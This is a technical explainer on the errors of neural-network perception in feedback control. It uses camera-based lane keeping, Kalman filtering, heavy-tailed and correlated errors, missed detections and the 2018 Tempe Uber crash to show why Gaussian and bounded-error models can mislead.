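# Errors of learned perception in feedback control: why Gaussian and bounded-error models fail, and how much data uncertainty quantification needs

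## Learned perception as a sensor in a feedback loop

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, and acts on the difference, usually many times a second. Autopilots, cruise control and thermostats all work this way. Classical control theory was developed for sensors such as gyroscopes and pressure gauges, which have a stated range and noise level, and proofs that a loop will stay stable use those figures as inputs. A camera has no comparable figure for distance from the lane centre, because an image contains that distance only implicitly. Engineers now commonly train a neural network to extract it. Such a network is a perception map, meaning a learned function from a sensor reading, such as an image, to an estimate of part of the system's state. The safety of the loop depends on how wrong that estimate can be. Connecting the network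 to a controller in place of an ordinary sensor is easy, but it is much harder to determine how large its errors can be and how many labelled images are needed to find out.

### The loop and its symbols

The running example is a car that keeps its lane with a single camera. Lee (2026), in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles*, simulates one at 20 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. The camera delivers 40 images a second, so the car travels half a metre between images. Four numbers make up its state x(k) at time step k: the lateral offset from the lane centre, the heading relative to the lane, and the rate at which each of these changes. Vehicle mechanics supplies the equation of motion,

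x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Hw(k),

where u(k) is the steering angle and w(k) collects the disturbances, in this case mainly the curvature of the road. The matrices A, B and H follow from the car's mass, tyre stiffness and speed, so the theory treats them as known. The image is

z(k) = q(x(k)),

and nobody can write q down, since it would have to describe the road, the paint, the light and the lens. Each image in Lee's simulation consists of about 156,000 numbers. The perception map p reduces them to two:

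y(k) = p(z(k)) = Cx(k) + e(k).

The matrix C picks the offset and the heading out of the state, and e(k) is the perception error, the output of the map minus the true value. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, set up the problem in this form. The last equation holds for any p because it only defines e(k). Assumptions enter when an engineer makes claims about e. An accurate p can exist only if different positions look different to the camera. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, consider this a reasonable assumption in surroundings with enough visual features.

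The model is slightly too simple for a real road. Fog changes the image without changing the car's state, so Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the output as a function of both the state and the environment. The perception map also sometimes returns nothing even though the lane marking is there. When it misses a detection in this way, y(k) does not exist, and no value of e(k) describes the failure. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) therefore treats misdetection and measurement noise as separate classes of error.

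### What the two theories assume about the error

The Kalman filter is the standard way to turn a stream of noisy measurements into a running estimate x̂(k) of the whole state, including the rates of change that the perception map does not estimate. One line does the work:

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + L(y(k) − Cx̂(k)).

The first two terms predict the new state from the old estimate using the laws of motion. The bracketed term is the innovation, the difference between the measurement and the filter's prediction of it. The matrix L sets how strongly the innovation changes the estimate. L is calculated from A, C and the covariances of w and e, and is smaller when the sensor is assumed to be noisier. This calculation doesn't use the measurements, so if the camera starts to perform badly, neither L nor the computed accuracy of the estimate changes.

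The theory makes four assumptions about e. Its mean is zero, so errors to the left and right cancel in the long run. It is independent over time and of the car's position, so neither earlier errors nor the position help predict it. Its covariance is known. Finally, it is Gaussian, so large errors are extremely rare. An error beyond five standard deviations should occur about once in 1.7 million images, or once in twelve hours of driving at 40 images a second. The first three assumptions, together with similar ones about w, are enough to make the filter the best linear estimator. With the Gaussian assumption, no nonlinear estimator can beat it, and probabilities can be computed from the covariance. Lee follows this standard practice, using zero-mean white noise (independent from one step to the next) with a covariance that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 millimetres in the offset.

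Dean and colleagues reject the Gaussian assumption for perception errors. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) explains that the error's distribution depends on the state and on how far that state lies from the training data. Robust control uses no probabilities and assumes only that the error e(k) stays in a known set, for instance that its size never exceeds a number ε. The error may vary in any way within that set. It may stay at +ε for an hour, or change sign with the timing that disturbs the car most. One branch of robust control limits the total energy of the error signal. Dean and colleagues prefer L1 control, which limits the error's size at every step, because the edge of a lane and the end stop of a steering rack are also limits at every step.

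Robust control of this kind needs one number to describe the loop, the error gain G. This is the largest state deviation that perception errors of size at most one can cause in the closed loop. With a linear controller, the deviation scales in proportion to the errors, so errors of size at most ε cause a deviation of at most Gε. Dean and colleagues use this to guarantee that the car's distance from its target path is at most Gε more than it would be with perfect perception.

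A stripped-down car shows what G measures. Forget heading and speed, call the offset d, and let each control step move the car sideways by a fraction K of the measured offset:

d(k+1) = d(k) − K(d(k) + e(k)).

With K = 0.2, a constant error of 10 centimetres shifts the car until it drives 10 centimetres off centre, and no other pattern of errors up to that size does worse, so G = 1. Independent zero-mean errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres largely cancel, so the car's offset has a standard deviation of only 3.3 centimetres. A more aggressive controller with K = 1.5 has G = 3, and the worst errors for it alternate in sign. No stabilizing choice of K brings G below 1. A Kalman filter between the camera and controller cannot do so either, because it cannot distinguish a constant error in the only position sensor from a displaced car.

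That threefold difference between constant and independent errors matters when interpreting robustness tests. Lee multiplied the outputs of the perception map by random factors at each step and raised the noise level until the car left its lane. On the road surface with the most grip, this happened at 2.0% on one track and 2.3% on the other. The added noise had zero mean and was independent from step to step, so the test covers roughly the kind of error the filter was designed for. It does not measure how large a persistent error would make the same car leave its lane.

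### Three kinds of statement about the error

People can mean different things when they call a perception map accurate. Most often they mean that its average error over a set of test images is small. They can also mean that the error stays below a bound with a stated probability, such as below 30 centimetres in 99% of images drawn from a described source. The probability that the error lies within the bound is called the coverage. Or they can mean that the map has a uniform error bound, which the error does not exceed at any state in a stated region, such as every offset up to 1.5 metres.

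Suppose a test on recorded drives gives the following results (the figures are invented).

| Offset of the car from the lane centre | Share of test images | Size of the error in the offset |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 m | 95% | 0.02 m |
| 0.5 m to 1.0 m | 3% | 0.10 m |
| 1.0 m to 1.5 m | 2% | 1.20 m |

The average error is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 1.20 = 0.046 metres, which is small for a 4-metre lane. But the error stays below 30 centimetres in only 98% of the images, so the claim of 99% coverage is false. The claim that it stays below 30 centimetres at every offset up to 1.5 metres is also false, because the error reaches four times that limit. From the average alone, Markov's inequality guarantees an error below 30 centimetres in only about 85% of images, so the coverage could have been much worse than 98%.

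Coverage does not give a uniform bound either. If the last row made up 0.5% of the test images instead of 2%, the claim of 99% coverage would be true, but the error at 1.2 metres from the centre would be just as large. At 40 images a second, a 99% guarantee for a single image also allows an average of 24 violations a minute, which could be spread out or all occur in one bend.

Safety proofs tend to require a uniform error bound. Miao and colleagues base theirs on a perception contract, which assigns a set of possible outputs to each state and requires the actual output to lie in that set for every state in a region and every environment under consideration. They obtained a weaker result from data. Their method inverts the contract, mapping an output to the set of states that could have produced it, and a network trained on about 5,000 samples produced sets that contained the true state in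 91.2% of test cases. The method restored safety in 33 of the 45 simulated scenarios in which the uncorrected car had failed. They attribute the other 12 failures to moments when the true state lay outside the set.

### Why feedback makes the difference

The average error would be a fair summary of a perception map that only labels stored photographs, since an error on one photograph has no effect on the next. In a feedback loop, the perception error at step k affects the steering, which moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next image and so the next error. Sato and Chen (2022) had to include this dependence in their lane detection tests in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, so they synthesized each new camera frame from the position to which earlier detections had steered the car.

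With the map from the table and K = 0.2, the stripped-down car returns to the centre after small disturbances. But if a gust pushes it 1.1 metres to the left, and the map's error there is 1.2 metres to the right, the map outputs 1.1 − 1.2 = −0.1 metres. This places the car slightly right of centre, so the controller steers it further left, to 1.12 metres, then 1.136, and so on towards 1.2 metres, where the output is zero and the steering stops. The car stays there after the gust ends. If it is 1.8 metres wide, its left wheels are then 10 centimetres outside the lane. Every further image belongs to the last row of the table, which held 2% of the test data, and the average error on this drive approaches 1.2 metres. Sato and Chen describe a plausible cause of such errors: a detector that misses the left line of the car's own lane but finds the next line further out can lead the controller to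 steer left.

The average and the coverage both describe a particular collection of images, but the feedback loop produces a different collection. A uniform bound holds regardless of how often the car visits each position, but only within the region for which it was established. In theory, the faulty part of that region can be arbitrarily small. Dean and Recht construct an unstable system that goes out of control because of a perception error at a single point.

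Experiments with driving software broadly agree, but differ on how often the average misleads. Sato and Chen found frame-by-frame accuracy a poor guide to how far a car strays from the lane centre. The usual accuracy score counts a point on a lane line as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the truth, and it gives lines two lanes away the same weight as the car's own. *LSM* (2024), which proposes a safety metric for lane detectors, found that accuracy and safety go together in most of its scenarios, but that accuracy scores mislead in some. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, studied motion planners, which choose a path and are not perception maps. They compared the average distance between planned and recorded paths with the score each planner earned when it drove in simulation. The rank correlation across seven planners was −0.36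 (p = 0.43). Larger distances tended to go with lower driving scores, as expected, but with seven planners a correlation would have to reach nearly 0.8 in size to be significant. The result is therefore weak evidence against the average error as a predictor and no evidence for it. A score based on collisions, departures from the road and progress in recorded scenes did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. So tests without feedback can be informative if they score the consequences of an error and not just its size.

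Miao and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they changed only the source of the measurements. Their simulated car had to keep its lane and its distance from a vehicle ahead in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in every scenario when the input was the true state. When the input came from two neural networks instead, the car left the lane or hit the other vehicle in 45 scenarios and was safe only in the nine with clear weather.

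## What the errors of learned perception look like

An engineer can measure the errors of a perception map by running it on labelled images. If the Kalman filter's assumptions held, the errors would look like independent draws from a single bell curve centred on zero. In practice their average may not be zero, their size changes with the car's position and the weather, very large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, and a bad error tends to last for many images in a row. For some images the map gives no output. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sorts these problems into three classes for controller design: random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. Analysing data requires a finer division, because one kind of error can look like another.

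### Bias

A biased map errs in one direction on average. A map becomes biased if the camera is knocked slightly askew after training, or if all the labels are off by the same few centimetres. In the second case, the usual test cannot reveal the bias because the test labels have the same error.

The test compares the average error over n images with s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the errors. A minute of driving at 40 images a second gives 2,400 images, so if s is 10 centimetres, s/√n is 0.2 centimetres. An average error of 1 centimetre would then be strong evidence of bias if the errors were independent. But if each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further image, the 2,400 images estimate the average only about as precisely as 60 independent ones would. Using 60 for n raises s/√n to 1.3 centimetres, so a minute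 of driving is too short to reveal a bias of 1 centimetre.

For some tasks, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), a study of nine networks that locate objects in three dimensions, treats overestimating the distance to a truck as more dangerous than underestimating it. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) does the same, because a car that places an obstacle too near will only drive more cautiously. In lane keeping, neither direction is safe because the lane has an edge on both sides.

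### Dependence on the state and the scene

A bias of +20 centimetres in left-hand bends and −20 centimetres in right-hand bends can cancel out in the overall average. An engineer can find it by plotting the errors against a quantity that might explain them, such as road curvature, distance, brightness or the car's offset. If the error doesn't depend on that quantity, the points form a level band of constant width around zero. If the band curves, the average error depends on the quantity, and if it widens, the spread of the errors does.

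Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, tested a controller design method on an extreme case. They gave a simulated vehicle a heading measurement with an error of sin(a + b), where a and b are the vehicle's two position coordinates. The error ranges from −1 to +1 radian (±57 degrees). A histogram of the errors shows only a wide spread around zero, but the errors form a sine curve when plotted against a + b, so anyone who knows the position can subtract them.

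Occlusion is harder to deal with. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of Faster R-CNN, a neural network that draws boxes around objects, on the pedestrian videos of the MOT-17 dataset. It detected a pedestrian with an average probability of only 0.529. The design is a decade old, so this average is a poor guide to the performance of current detectors. The more general finding is that the probability depended on how much of the pedestrian was visible, and that one curve fitted all the videos fairly well. Standard tracking models let the probability of detection depend only on the pedestrian's own position, but visibility also depends on where other people are standing.

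### Heavy tails

Changes in the scene can also give the errors a heavy-tailed distribution, in which large errors are far more frequent than in a Gaussian of the same variance. Suppose that a perception map has Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres in clear weather and 20 centimetres in fog, and that a tenth of the images show fog. The standard deviation over all the images is 6.6 centimetres. An error beyond five standard deviations, or 33 centimetres, occurs about once in 100 images, compared with once in 1.7 million for a Gaussian with the same standard deviation.

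A quantile plot shows such tails. The engineer sorts the n errors from smallest to largest and plots the i-th against the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability (i − 0.5)/n. Gaussian errors fall on a straight line whose slope is their standard deviation. For heavy-tailed errors, the plot follows a line in the middle but bends up at the right end and down at the left.

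Kurtosis condenses the same information into one number:

κ = average of (e − ē)⁴ / [average of (e − ē)²]²,

where ē is the average error. A Gaussian has κ = 3. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides, has κ = 6, and the mixture of clear weather and fog has κ = 25. The fourth power makes the measure unstable, since a single huge error can determine the result for a whole dataset.

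A tail index describes only the large errors. It assumes that the probability of an error larger than t falls like t^(−α), so that with α = 3 an error twice as large is eight times rarer. The Hill estimator takes the k + 1 largest absolute errors, m₁ down to m₍k+1₎, and computes

1/α ≈ (1/k) × [ln(m₁/m₍k+1₎) + … + ln(m₍k₎/m₍k+1₎)].

If the tail follows a power law, the estimate stays roughly constant over a range of k. For Gaussian or Laplace errors, whose tails fall faster than any power law, the estimate keeps rising as k shrinks relative to the size of the dataset. The Student-t distribution with d degrees of freedom has α = d and approaches a Gaussian as d grows.

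| Distribution of the errors | Kurtosis | Beyond 3 standard deviations | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 7 × 10²² |
| Laplace | 6 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Student-t, d = 3 | infinite | 1 in 72 | 1 in 310 | 1 in 2,400 |

The Laplace and Student-t rows agree at three standard deviations but differ by a factor of almost 600 at ten. A few hundred test images would hardly distinguish the two, because most of the difference lies in errors that such a test is unlikely to contain.

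Measurements on a learned estimator show the same difficulty. *ReNiL* (2025) describes a network that estimates a pedestrian's movement from inertial sensors and models its own errors with a Laplace distribution. Intervals computed from the model contained 57.7%, 95.0% and 99.2% of the actual errors, slightly less than they should have. A probability plot, which is similar to a quantile plot, showed that the model fit small and medium errors but not large ones, where a safety argument would rely on it most. The best-fitting distribution also shifted between Gaussian and Laplace depending on the time scale.

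Heavy-tailed errors also occur without neural networks. *Spatial constraints improve filtering of measurement noise from animal tracks* (2025) models the errors in ordinary GPS positions with a Student-t distribution, and notes that they are closer to Gaussian when the receiver has more satellites in view.

### Missed and false detections

None of these diagnostics account for missed detections. In Krejčí and colleagues' results, Faster R-CNN missed nearly half of the pedestrians and drew an average of 1.55 boxes per image that matched no pedestrian. Yet when it did find a pedestrian, the errors in the box's position and size had standard deviations of 5 to 8 pixels in an image 1,080 pixels high, so the network would look like a precise sensor if judged by those errors alone.

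The analyst decides where a large error becomes a missed detection. Before computing any error, the analyst has to match outputs to objects, usually by setting a maximum distance or a minimum overlap. Buerkle and colleagues point out that a large position error can equally count as a missed detection plus a false detection. A strict matching rule therefore moves the tail of the position errors into the detection statistics, so two groups with different rules can measure the same network and disagree about whether its errors are heavy-tailed.

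Most missed and false detections do no harm. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored each missed object by the hardest braking it would demand, and each persistent phantom object by the speed a car would lose in braking for it. On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds. These shares depend on the thresholds, and they do not regard the scores as a substitute for closed-loop tests. Buerkle and colleagues also doubt that a universal threshold exists. They suggest two benchmarks: a position error of about 1 metre, which can put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb, and a speed error of about 3 metres per second, which can confuse a standing pedestrian with a moving one.

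### Errors that last

Successive images from a moving car are nearly identical. A network that misreads one will probably misread the next in the same way. The autocorrelation at lag h measures this:

r(h) = Σ (e(k) − ē)(e(k+h) − ē) / Σ (e(k) − ē)².

For n independent errors, about 95% of the sample autocorrelations at lags h = 1, 2, 3 and so on lie within ±2/√n. Autocorrelations that stay well above this range for many lags indicate persistent errors.

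Persistent errors are also harder to catch while driving. Buerkle and colleagues analysed a monitor that checks whether an object's measured motion is physically possible. The monitor raises an alarm when the measured speed jumps, because the jump implies an impossible acceleration. But a constant speed error implies no acceleration, so it shows up only as a mismatch between predicted and measured positions, which takes time to grow.

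For missed detections, the lengths of the gaps take the place of autocorrelation. If a map detects the lane in 90% of images and the misses are independent, the probability that it fails on 40 given images in a row, or one second, is 10⁻⁴⁰. The misses could instead follow a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a detection depends only on whether the previous image gave one. With a 5% chance of recovery per image, an average gap lasts half a second, and the map can still detect the lane in 90% of images. About one gap in eight then lasts longer than a second, during which the car travels 20 metres. A gap that long occurs roughly every 39 seconds.

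Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested early on how such gaps affect a car. They replaced the perception software in Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system, with a perception error model, a program that takes the true positions of objects in a simulator and adds errors to them. In the first scenario, Apollo approached a vehicle moving at 7, 10 or 15 metres per second and followed it to a red light. A two-state Markov chain determined when the vehicle was visible to Apollo. The researchers varied the share of time the vehicle was visible from 0 to 100% and the average time between switches up to 10 seconds, and ran each setting at least 30 times.

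Collisions became rarer as the detection frequency rose to about 75%, and further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more. If the gaps were short enough, Apollo could avoid a collision even at a low detection frequency. The two quantities are partly linked, since the longest gap in a run tends to grow as the frequency falls. The error settings were also chosen by hand, and the software is now old. But the mechanism is simple and should hold for other settings and newer software, because a car that brakes for half a second, coasts briefly and brakes again still slows down.

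In a second scenario they left detection unchanged and added independent Gaussian noise to a pedestrian's position, up to 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction. The amount of noise made no major difference to safety. When the pedestrian was standing in the road, Apollo failed even without errors, so that failure was due to its planning and tells us nothing about perception. The result for a crossing pedestrian is more informative, but independent noise averages out.

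Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, replaced the hand-made settings with measured ones. They ran Apollo's perception software on 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, and compared the output with the labelled positions. They divided the area around the car into cells of 30 degrees by 10 metres, with four levels of visibility in each. For each combination of cell and visibility, they used a Markov chain for detection and a Gaussian for the errors in distance and direction, which together take seven parameters. Where a cell had little data, they also drew on neighbouring cells.

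They fitted one version of the model for a front camera alone, one for lidar (a laser scanner) alone, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They then simulated three scenarios 500 times with each version. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they treat as a collision.

| Scenario | Camera alone | Lidar alone | All sensors |
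|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Car follows a slower vehicle | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding a vehicle made the pedestrian scenario safer because Apollo drove more slowly behind it. In the first row, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other models did, but its position errors were so large that Apollo did not recognise the coming collision. This seems to conflict with the 2020 result that position noise hardly mattered. This may be because the earlier noise averaged to zero everywhere, whereas the fitted model has an average error in each cell, which lasts as long as the pedestrian stays there. The camera's errors may also have been larger.

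The 2023 model has three limitations. It generates no false detections. The nuScenes labels come only twice a second, so the data contain no information about gaps shorter than half a second. Finally, Piazzoni and colleagues matched an output to an object only if the two were within 10 metres, so a larger position error could enter the model only as a missed detection.

### The Tempe crash

A system can detect an object almost continuously and still lose the information it needs. Late on 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman wheeling a bicycle across the road, far from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never predicted her path correctly. The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second.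 The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the system interpreted its detections of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, changing several times | changing between the two |
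| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previously detected positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Because a velocity can't be calculated from a single position, the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. Once the class had stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. The woman was walking across the lanes, and until 1.5 seconds before impact neither prediction put her in the car's path.

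The car could have stopped in those seconds. The system limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within these limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop, and the car was still about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. The system detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. This precaution against false detections used up most of the remaining time, even though Buerkle and colleagues class such detections as a matter of comfort and not of safety.

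The crash had other causes besides perception. The operator, whose job was to intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture and oversight. Uber told the investigators that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

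Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced this mechanism in simulations in 2020. Apollo received a perfect detection of a crossing pedestrian in every frame, but with some probability it lost the track and treated her as a new object. Safety fell as this probability rose. When it was near 0.5, Apollo could no longer estimate her velocity and did not brake. Frequent short failures were the dangerous kind here, although in the car-following scenario they had been easier to handle than rare long ones. A vehicle ahead is already in the car's path, so Apollo needs its position only occasionally to keep braking. To predict where a crossing pedestrian will be, Apollo needs her velocity, and estimating that requires an unbroken run of detections.

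### Why networks make these errors

Many large errors occur when a network matches the wrong feature. Lane lines, windows and fence posts repeat, and a network that mistakes one for its neighbour is wrong by the distance between them, however precisely it locates the feature. In Sato and Chen's example, the lane detector makes this error when it follows the next line further out. Consecutive images show the same lines, so the wrong match can persist until the view changes.

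Other images do not contain enough information to determine the state. Sun and colleagues allow for this by letting different states produce the same output, in which case no later calculation can recover the true state. Training on mean squared error then produces a compromise. Suppose that, among images with a certain faded marking, the true offset is 0.1 metres in 80% of cases and 1.1 metres in the other 20%. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average, 0.3 metres, which is never right. Always estimating 0.1 metres would be exactly right in 80% of cases, but its mean squared error is higher (0.20 against 0.16 square metres).

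The same training objective also biases the output towards common positions. Suppose that the offsets in the training data are Gaussian around the lane centre with standard deviation s, and that an image reveals the offset up to Gaussian noise with standard deviation v. The best output in terms of mean squared error multiplies the noisy reading by s²/(s² + v²). At a true offset d, the average error is then

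−d × v²/(s² + v²).

With s = 0.3 metres and v = 0.1 metres, the map underestimates every offset by 10% on average, so the car looks closer to the centre than it is. The error is negligible near the centre but reaches 12 centimetres at an offset of 1.2 metres.

Finally, networks perform poorly in situations that were rare in their training data. Human drivers rarely drift 1.2 metres from the lane centre, so recorded drives contain few images taken from that position. Buerkle and colleagues give the related example of a detector that misses a type of object because its training did not adequately cover that type.

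More training data can reduce errors caused by gaps in the range of positions, weather and objects, provided the new data come from those gaps. Another thousand hours of careful driving in the middle of the lane would leave the 10% bias unchanged, while data spread more evenly, with s = 1 metre, would reduce it to 1%. No amount of data will let a camera-based system detect what is behind a parked van or distinguish two positions that look the same. Correcting these errors requires another sensor, another viewpoint or information from earlier images. An engineer can check which kind of error dominates by training once on half the data and once on all of it, then comparing the errors in each condition.

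The method of Sun and colleagues separates the two kinds in a formula. It predicts the perception error from the perceived state x̂, the output of the perception system, with a Gaussian process, a technique that interpolates between data points and attaches a variance to each prediction:

V(x̂) = [k(x̂, x̂) − bᵀ(M + N)⁻¹b] + s²(x̂).

The function k measures how closely related the errors at two perceived states are. The vector b holds its values between x̂ and each data point, M holds its values between the data points, and N holds the noise variances at those points. The bracketed term is large when x̂ is far from the data and shrinks as samples accumulate nearby. The last term is the spread among true states that produce the same output. Sampling further makes the estimate of this spread more accurate but does not reduce it. If no safe controller exists even with added samples, the algorithm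 returns the perceived states where it failed, so the user knows where to improve the perception system.

Another remedy is a training objective that penalises safety-critical errors more heavily. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* added one to SparseDrive, which learns perception and planning together, and reduced its collision rate by nearly 30%.

### When a Gaussian is good enough

A Gaussian model can still describe errors that look heavy-tailed in a single histogram if its mean and variance depend on the state and the scene. In the fog example, the errors are heavy-tailed only when pooled across weather conditions. Dividing each error by the standard deviation for its weather, 2 or 20 centimetres, turns them all into draws from one standard Gaussian, with κ = 3.

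For this to work, the system has to recognise the conditions while driving. If it mistakes one foggy image in ten for a clear one, the errors on 1% of all images have a standard deviation ten times the stated one. About one image in 160 then has an error beyond five stated standard deviations. The rescaled errors should also give a straight quantile plot and show little autocorrelation. Missed detections need a separate model, such as the Markov chains that Piazzoni and colleagues combined with their Gaussians in 2023.

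A Gaussian in a published model is not in itself evidence that the model's errors are Gaussian, because the designer may have chosen it as a sensible default when little was known about the errors. Krejčí and colleagues, for example, chose one because it adds the least information when only the mean and covariance are known.

Sun and colleagues offer better evidence because they tested the consequences in a closed loop. In the driving simulator CARLA, a neural network detected the lane lines, and the Gaussian process supplied a region that should contain the true state with 95% confidence. They started the car in positions from which it would leave the lane within a second without steering. The car left the lane in 61% of the ten-second runs without the Gaussian process, but when they used it, they found controllers that kept the car in the lane despite the perception errors. They add that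 the confidence applies to each state separately, not to a whole trajectory.

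## How non-Gaussian errors mislead a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter outputs an estimate of the state and a covariance for the estimate's error. The rest of the driving software may use both, for instance by slowing the car when the covariance is large. Errors that break the filter's assumptions make the estimate worse, but they often leave the covariance small, so the software doesn't detect the problem.

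### One outlier and one bias

A single number is enough to show this. Let the car's lateral offset d wander by a random amount from one image to the next, with a standard deviation of 3.6 centimetres, and let the camera measure d with independent errors of standard deviation 10 centimetres. Known steering moves the car and the estimate equally, so it drops out. The filter is then

d̂(k) = d̂(k−1) + L(y(k) − d̂(k−1)),

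where d̂(k) already includes the measurement at step k. The gain L comes from three equations, applied again at every step:

M = P + Q,  L = M/(M + R),  P = (1 − L)M.

Q is the variance of the car's wandering (12.9 cm²), and R is the variance of the camera's errors (100 cm²). M is the variance of the prediction, and P is the variance after the measurement. L settles at 0.3 and P at 30 cm², a standard deviation of 5.5 centimetres, whatever the starting value.

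None of these equations contains a measurement, so P stays at 30 cm² whatever the camera reports. Yang and Boyd (2025) treat this as an advantage in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*, because an engineer can compute the gain in advance and the car's computer then does only a few multiplications per image.

Suppose one measurement is wrong by 1 metre, or ten standard deviations. The estimate jumps by 30 centimetres, more than five times its computed standard deviation. The next correct measurement reduces the shift to 21 centimetres, and the one after that to 15. After ten images, or a quarter of a second, less than 1 centimetre is left. An error of 10 metres would have moved the estimate by 3 metres. *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a single bad measurement can distort the output of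 a Kalman filter without limit.

A constant bias of 10 centimetres is smaller than that outlier, but its effect on the estimate does not decay. After seven images it has shifted the estimate by more than 9 centimetres, and the shift then approaches the full 10. The estimate stays wrong by almost two of the filter's computed standard deviations for as long as the bias lasts.

### Correlated errors

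Most lasting errors of a perception map fall between these two cases. Suppose that the camera's errors still have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, but that each has a correlation of 0.9 with the next. For large n, the average of n such measurements is only as precise as the average of

n × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) = n/19

independent ones. The filter counts all n as independent.

This matters even with a gain of 0.3, at which the filter averages over only a few images. The filter computes a standard deviation of 5.5 centimetres, but the actual one is 9.5, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true offset about 74% of the time. A single raw measurement has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so filtering barely reduces the error. Filters with a smaller gain average over more images and are even more overconfident. In the limit of a very small gain, the camera contributes 19 times the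 variance that the filter accounts for.

### Testing whether the covariance is right

Engineers test a filter for consistency by checking whether its actual errors agree with its computed covariance. On drives where the true offset is known, they divide each squared estimation error by P, and the average should be 1. A second test uses only the innovations, so it works on any drive. The innovations should have variance M + R, so the average of each squared innovation divided by M + R should also be 1. With Gaussian errors, this average over n innovations falls within 2√(2/n) of 1 about 95% of the time. Successive innovations should also be uncorrelated, since any pattern in them is information the filter has not used.

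The table gives the long-run averages for the filter above when the camera's errors differ from the assumed ones.

| Actual errors of the camera | Squared estimation error ÷ P | Squared innovation ÷ (M + R) | Correlation between successive innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| as assumed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| standard deviation of 20 cm, not 10 | 2.8 | 3.5 | −0.11 |
| constant bias of 10 cm | 4.3 | 1 | 0 |
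| autocorrelation of 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

In the last row, the filter is badly overconfident, yet its innovations are smaller than they should be, because the estimate follows the slowly changing errors and so agrees with the next measurement. An engineer who looked only at the size of the innovations would conclude that R was too large and lower it, which would raise the gain, shrink P and make the overconfidence worse. The correlation between innovations reveals the problem. With 100 images (2.5 seconds of driving), chance alone rarely produces a correlation beyond ±0.2.

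Once the estimate has absorbed the bias, the innovations no longer show it, and only a comparison with the true offset or with another sensor reveals it. Outliers are easy to see in individual innovations but can be missed in an average. The innovation from the 1-metre error is 8.4 times its expected standard deviation, but it raises the average in the third column by only 0.03 over a minute of driving.

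### Missed detections

When the perception map returns nothing, the filter can skip the correction and carry its prediction forward. For a car that merely wanders, the variance P then grows slowly, by Q at every missed image. P therefore depends on which measurements arrive, though still not on their values. The variance grows much faster in an unstable system, where the dynamics amplify any error. In the scalar system x(k+1) = ax(k) + w(k) with a greater than 1, each missed measurement multiplies the variance by a² and then adds Q.

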